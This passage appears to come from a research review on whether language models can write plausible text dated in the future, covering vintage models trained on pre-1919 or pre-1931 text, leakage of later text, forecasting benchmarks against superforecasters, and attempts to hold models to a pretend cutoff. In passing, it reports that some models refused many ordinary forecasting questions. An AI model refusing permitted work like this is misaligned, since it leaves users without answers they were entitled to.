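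This fits what Hubinger and colleagues would expect from a predictor whose "camera" stopped in 1918. All its text comes from before 1919, so it would continue a sentence about when a wall in Berlin fell as if it were about some earlier wall. The prompts encourage this reading because they describe the events as past and leave the date to be filled in. Eight prompts to a 349-million-parameter model can show that this misreading occurs, but not how common it is or whether a prompt clearly dated 1989 would prevent it.

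Kocur also compared the models' loss on 14 later words or phrases, including the Polish for "computer" and "internet", with their loss on 14 terms from the period, such as "telegraph" and "rouble". Each term ended a sentence written in an old-fashioned style. The largest model's loss was 3.95 bits per byte on the later terms and 0.89 on the period ones. For Bielik, a modern Polish model with 1.6 billion parameters, the losses were 1.26 and 1.39.

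Low surprise at a term doesn't mean the model predicted the thing it names. "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, had a surprise of 8.17 bits per byte. The Polish for "second world war" had only 0.73, less than the average period term, because all three words were ordinary in 1900. In the event tests too, a description made of familiar words can score well even when the event itself would have astonished people.

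Another of Kocur's experiments compared two ways of telling a model when a text was written. He first gave two modern Polish models a header stating that the text below came from a 1905 newspaper and used the spelling of the time. They still used the modern form of a common word ending more than 95% of the time, about as often as without the header. When he gave them four passages from the period instead, the share fell to 45% for Bielik and 77% for a smaller model. The second method can't be used for a future date, because no text from that date exists yet.

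### Later text in old collections

All these tests depend on keeping misdated documents and later editors' additions out of the training data. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's text with software that flags anachronistic phrases, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

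If the leaked text is mostly about the 1930s and 1940s, it would lower talkie's loss for those decades and make the 1950s rise in its surprise curve look steeper. Leakage could then partly explain why talkie appears to predict the near future better than the distant future.

Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from their text, then used a recall test to look for any remaining leakage. They asked each model whether it knew about an event, what the event was and when it took place. The test used 1,744 of their events. It left out any whose description contained a year, and any that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, couldn't identify and date. Gemini also marked the answers. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the detail.

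| Model, after tuning to answer questions | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Low recall of events after the cutoff suggests that little later text leaked into the training data, but this evidence is weaker for models that also recall few events from before the cutoff. TypewriterLM's 0.1% is about one of 1,168 events. The model recalls only about 6% of the events it should know. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, one recalled event suggests that around 16 leaked, or 1.4%. The true number could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an ordinary one.

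The recall test checks for leakage, not forecasting ability. Its questions treat events as if they had already happened, so a model without leakage should output "I don't know", and a correct answer suggests leakage. TypewriterLM, for example, generated the statement that the International Labour Organization was established in 1919 at a conference in Washington. The organisation did begin in 1919 and held its first conference in Washington. Nobody could have known those details in 1913, so the answer almost certainly comes from leaked text, although Luo and colleagues haven't found the source.

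They traced two other leaks to publications that ran for many years. The catalogue date for a series can be the year it began, so a filter that relies on this date lets in much later volumes. A series on American mineral resources that started in 1882 mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. The journal of the US House of Representatives, which started in 1789, exposed an earlier version of the model to the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

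Kocur audited his Polish collection before training. He searched for telltale words, publishers' notices and dates, and removed about 3,700 documents, some of them duplicates. The name "Hitler" appeared in 331 documents before the audit and in none afterwards. The search needed care because genuine old documents can also contain such words and later dates. "Stalin" was already a surname in the press of 1914, a 1908 loan had repayments until 1968, and a comic story from 1905 was set in 1953.

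After training, Kocur still found at least 90 later documents in the collection, including translations of Proust from the late 1930s, and he estimates that later text makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of it. He also checked that his word test didn't just reflect the audit's list of forbidden words. On 14 other modern words, such as the Polish for "penicillin" and "laser", the largest model's loss was almost the same, at 4.00 bits per byte.

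Modern AI can also introduce leakage. Levine and colleagues found that the newest transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages. The team also used Claude models to help train talkie for conversation, and afterward the 7-billion-parameter version answered in modern-style lists. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by building their training answers almost entirely from words in the old source passages.

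### Small models and poor scans

A model needs knowledge of its own period to extrapolate from it, and these models have poor knowledge of theirs. Talkie correctly recalls and dates about a third of the events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM about one in sixteen. On HellaSwag, talkie scores 49.8%, only slightly above the 48.8% of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Bad transcription is part of the reason. Levine and colleagues trained models on the same old texts transcribed by ordinary scanning software and by people. For a given amount of computation, models trained on the software's transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of those trained on the human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Kocur tried to correct 20 scanned passages by hand but had to give up on nine because they no longer made sense, for example where the software had mixed the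 lines of neighbouring columns.

Subject matter and period also explain part of why talkie did worse than its modern twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number skills.

Better models might make fewer errors like the ten-day steamships. They might also write more convincingly, since talkie's untuned version has the best likelihood scores in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, but does poorly when it generates text. It is less clear that larger models and cleaner scans would fix the Berlin Wall answers, because even a perfect predictor of text from before 1919 could treat an undated sentence as being about something old.

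Increasing the size of Kocur's model from 107 to 349 million parameters lowered the loss on unseen period text from 1.249 to 1.149 bits per byte, but the gap between later and period words barely changed, from 3.13 to 3.06. This is only a little evidence about the effect of size, because both models are tiny. Most of the gap is also probably unavoidable, since no reader in 1918 could have expected the word "NKWD".

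A stronger test would compare vintage models of the same size with different cutoffs. ChronoGPT and DatedGPT allow this for recent years, and Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, would allow it over decades. The 1946 model could serve as an approximate control for the 1913 model on events between those years, since its training text covers that period. Larger models may follow, since Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They want to measure how forecasting improves with model size and declines with distance from the cutoff. The existing vintage models are too few and too different from each other to show this.

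## Forecasts and dated writing from deployed models

Deployed models are far more capable than any vintage model. By late 2026, the best forecasting systems built on them predicted events about as accurately as the best human forecasters, and the leading models could write text that closely matched a chosen past year. Writing a document from the future is a different task, and there is still no good test of whether these models can do it.

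### Questions from the daily news

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduced Daily Oracle, a test that turns each day's news into forecasting questions. Software picked six articles a day from five US news outlets. OpenAI's models then wrote questions that someone could have asked before each article appeared, such as what the starting price range of Google's Pixel 8a phone would be in May 2024. The study used 31,510 questions about events from 2020 to 2024.

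Over the five years, average accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 64.7% to 50.7%, about the level of guessing. On four-option questions, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the study. The table gives the accuracy of four of the study's models on the four-option questions, in percent.

| Model | Training cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
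| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 47.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy on these questions fell by about 4% per year before its training cutoff and 19% per year after it. But Claude's accuracy had already dropped by more than 7 points between questions about 2020 and 2023, even though its training period covered those events. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because training data contains less text about recent events.

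The study has no same-period control, but Claude can serve as a rough one for GPT-4 because Claude's training text covers one more year. Claude led GPT-4 by about 7 points from 2020 to 2022 and 13 points in 2023, so being out of date for most of 2023 may have lowered GPT-4's score by about 6 points. On yes/no questions, however, Claude's lead shrank in 2023, from 17.7 to 13.8 points.

Some of the wrong answers were refusals. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, refused to answer between 14% and 28% of the questions, and its accuracy on yes/no questions in 2024 was 36%, lower than random guessing would be expected to achieve.

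Dai and colleagues also gave the models five relevant news articles, published at least a day before the outcome. Recent articles helped, but accuracy still declined over the years. When the models received the article that contained the answer, accuracy approached 90%, but most models still did slightly worse on later questions. The researchers attribute this decline to outdated internal representations, but it could also mean that later questions were harder. The result differs from that of *Mind the Gap*, which found that older training text made no difference to reading comprehension.

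### AI systems and the best human forecasters

More recent results are much better. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

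Software generates half of the comparison's questions from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. Many AI systems probably do better than superforecasters on these, since they can look up a lot of data and calculate how often something has happened before. The other half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concern one-off events. In April, superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 points to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, Cassi's system ranked slightly above them.

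Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so ForecastBench has to estimate how the same people would do on today's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

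Market questions also come with the current market price, which is a good forecast. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that, as of August 11, none of the forecasters had beaten that price by more than chance could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Repeating the price is a persistence forecast, so people and AI systems may perform similarly on these questions partly because both stay close to the price.

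A separate competition on the forecasting platform Metaculus had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

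*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Specialised systems lead, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. The ForecastBench and Metaculus leaderboards are strong evidence because the systems submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

### Why good forecasts don't settle the question

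A forecasting question contains information about the future, because someone has chosen the event. One Daily Oracle question asks where the second known US case of bird flu in a human will be reported by March 2024. The question reveals that there will be a second case, so the model only has to choose the state. Without the question, a model writing that month's news would have to predict the bird flu case from among thousands of other possible events.

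The four options leave at most 2 bits of uncertainty. At Llama 3.1's average loss on events after its cutoff, a one-line description of 75 characters would take about 90 bits. Much of that is uncertainty about wording, but it also includes uncertainty about what to write about.

Forecasting systems also take steps that a language model doesn't take by default when it predicts text, such as an article under a 2030 headline. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

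A forecasting system could first predict the main events, and a model could then write an article about them. The article might be plausible, but its account of the future would come from those forecasts rather than from the model's response to a later date. It would also leave out any development that nobody thought to ask the forecasting system about.

The events in a document also have to fit together. Suppose two parties each have a 50% chance of winning an election, and a tax law has a 60% chance of passing if the first party wins but only 10% if the second does. The law's overall chance is 35%. If a model had each party win in half of its articles, and had the law pass in 35% of them regardless of who won, it would be calibrated on each question separately. But 17.5% of its articles would describe the second party winning and the law passing, when the chance of both happening is 5%.

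Writing a long document therefore requires many forecasts, each conditional on what the document has already described. Alexander reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. A new test was in preparation.

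AI progress is another weak point. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In one of his examples, from summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics by the end of the year. Answering a request for alignment research from 2035 depends heavily on forecasting AI progress, because AI's capabilities in 2035 will affect both what researchers have found and who or what writes the paper.

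### Writing to a date in the past

If a model can't match its writing to a date for which it has plenty of text, there is little reason to trust what it writes for a future date. *Chronologic* tests whether models can match their writing to dates from 1831 to 1930. Its 866 questions draw on 187 books and other texts, and each question gives a context, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897. Some questions ask for facts or missing phrases. The hardest ask for a passage that could have appeared in a particular publication, or for a line of dialogue that suits a fictional character.

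Another model, trained to date old texts, estimates when each answer seems to come from. The error in years is the average difference between that estimate and the requested date, and a positive number means the text sounds too modern. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so *Chronologic* also includes a fidelity score from 0 to 100, which compares the spread of estimated dates with the spread for real texts. A separate generation score measures whether the content of the longer answers fits the context. Real passages from the period score 90 on average.

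| Model | Error in years | Date fidelity | Generation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.1 | 19.6 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 65.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1.9 | 94.2 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 6.6 | 92.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.0 | 99.3 | 71.4 |
| Talkie, tuned for conversation | 12.6 | 87.7 | 32.9 |

The average error of OpenAI's models in matching a requested date fell from 79 years to 4 in about two years. GPT-6 Astra now matches the date better than talkie, which was trained only on text from before 1931, so training on old text doesn't by itself teach a model to tell one old decade from another.

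The context affects more than style. GPT-5.4's generation score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when it received the right questions with the wrong contexts. Newer models therefore use the description of when and where a text comes from, an improvement on the GPT-3.5 models that kept using "today" to mean the real present.

A classifier trained to tell real historical text from AI imitations gave GPT-6 Astra's historical writing only 23.7 out of 100 for authenticity. The models tend to exaggerate whatever makes the period different from today. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where people of the time wouldn't have, and women are improbably pious. Training GPT-4.1 further on old text raised its authenticity score from 11.9 to 88.4, but lowered its scores for filling in missing text and answering factual questions.

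A model asked for a document from 2035 might exaggerate in the same way and describe a counterfactual present, full of flying taxis and talk of how much has changed.

### No equivalent test for future dates

*Chronologic* has no version for future dates because it relies on real text from the requested date at every stage. Its dating model learned from such text, and its scores compare answers with real passages. Good control over dates between 1831 and 1930 shows that a model can choose among periods it has read about, but not that it can work out what an unseen period would be like.

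Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models switch from past to future tense near their cutoff years. This suggests that models treat later years as a future people talk about rather than as dates when text is written. Further training on text with shifted years moved the switch to the intended year in only one of eight models.

Researchers could build a test by waiting, or by using a model that is already a few years old. For example, they could ask a model with a 2023 cutoff for ordinary news reports dated 2026, without giving it any later news. A dating model trained on text up to 2026 could then estimate when the reports seem to have been written. If the estimates clustered around 2023, that would suggest persistence or a counterfactual present. They would also need to compare the events in many samples with what happened, since a model could get the style right and the events wrong.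 The Time-R1 experiments generated news for later months but included neither check.

### Pretending to have an earlier cutoff

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often use a backtest instead. They ask a current model about events that have already happened and tell it to use only what people knew at an earlier date. If the model has memorized an outcome, recalling it counts as a correct forecast. Suppose a model would forecast 60% of a set of questions correctly, but has memorized the answers to 30% of them. Its backtest accuracy would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%.

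Search results can leak answers too. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from Metaculus, describes a system that had a Brier score of 0.108 in a backtest on ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median forecast (lower is better). The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. If leaks made the same share of forecasts perfect, the average score would improve by about 0.002, which is most of the system's 0.003 lead. The share of forecasts affected could be higher, since each forecast may draw on several search results.

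Telling a model to forget later events only sometimes works. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested three models on questions whose answers depend indirectly on events after a pretend cutoff. All three models could answer the questions correctly without the cutoff. The table shows how often they chose the answer that would have been right at the cutoff date.

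| Model | Told the cutoff | Also told to think step by step | Also told to restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts with their dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate. Asai and colleagues think that reasoning leads the model to recall related facts, including ones from after the cutoff. This is a problem for backtests because forecasting systems rely on reasoning. Having the models restate the cutoff and recall dated facts helped all three, but they still failed on about 30% to 40% of the questions.

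In another test, Llama 3.3 was told to pretend that its knowledge ended zero to nine years before a named historical event, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. It correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with the basic instruction and 90% with the combined recall prompt. Step-by-step reasoning helped in this test, raising the rate from 72% to 82%. But "no" was the right answer whenever there was a pretended cutoff, so a prompt that made the model deny more events would also have scored well.

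### Changing the model's internal state

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, tried to reduce leakage by intervening inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that translate a model's internal state into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. A researcher can set one feature to a chosen value while the model is writing and convert the list back into an internal state:

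new state = W(z + (ν − zⱼ)eⱼ) + b

Here z is the list of feature values, zⱼ is the current value of feature j, and ν is the value it should have. The list eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. W and b, which come from training the autoencoder, turn features back into a state of the model.

To find features related to time, Merchant and Levy gave models old questions from the prediction market Kalshi, along with the date each market opened. They counted an answer as time-aware if it was the option traders had favoured at the time, and as using later knowledge if it was the eventual winner but hadn't been the favourite. They then looked for features that were more active in one group of answers than in the other. This method would also count a forecast that correctly went against the market as using later knowledge, though they assume that language models have no advantage over markets.

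Merchant and Levy found five candidate features in Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. Only one proved useful, which an existing catalogue labels "by and before". They amplified it while the model predicted which firms a company would try to buy, using a date about a year before a real acquisition became public. In another task, the model predicted what would drive a drug company's growth. Amplifying the feature substantially reduced mentions of facts from after the stated date, and the model kept at least 90% of its usual scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Suppressing the features associated with later knowledge had no useful effect.

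Steering made no reliable difference on the Kalshi questions. Merchant and Levy suspect that the models have no record of what people expected at the time, so steering them away from the real outcome doesn't lead them to the one people then thought most likely. Listing possible acquisitions is easier because many answers don't involve later facts.

These results suggest that models represent a time limit internally, and that strengthening this representation helps them follow instructions about dates. But leaving out later facts is different from judging what seemed likely on a given day. In Qwen 3.5, one feature appeared to reduce leakage partly by confusing the model about which period it was in. The experiments also used dates for which the models had training text. Amplifying the same feature for a date in 2035 wouldn't supply knowledge of what happens before then.

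### Remembering outcomes and using them

Even when a model remembers an outcome, that memory may not improve its forecasts much. *Reading or Remembering?* examines this with statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve. One test gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether the economy had grown by more or less than 2% a year. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen quarter of strong growth above a randomly chosen weak one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

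Models trained only on text from before the outcomes scored as high as 0.64 on this test, because their answers for different dates happened to match periods of stronger or weaker growth. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove memorization, and a modern model's score should instead be compared with that of a model trained only on earlier text. Six of the seven modern models scored higher than such a model, which is good evidence that they had memorized which years had strong growth.

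The researchers then used the models' readings of the documents to help estimate economic growth for 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024. Models that could have known the outcomes reduced the error by at most a few percent. With so few quarters, the test could reliably detect only reductions of at least 8.8% to 13.1%. Leakage was measurable in what the models remembered, but its effect on these forecasts remains unknown. Backtests can overstate foresight by very different amounts, depending on how directly the question prompts the model to recall the outcome.

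Testing only on events after a model's stated cutoff avoids most of this problem, but the boundary can be unclear. *LLMLagBench* measures cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events that nobody could have predicted exactly, scoring each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. It refused almost half of the questions about the middle period. Correct answers about that period could come from either memory or inference, so they are weak evidence of the model's ability to forecast.
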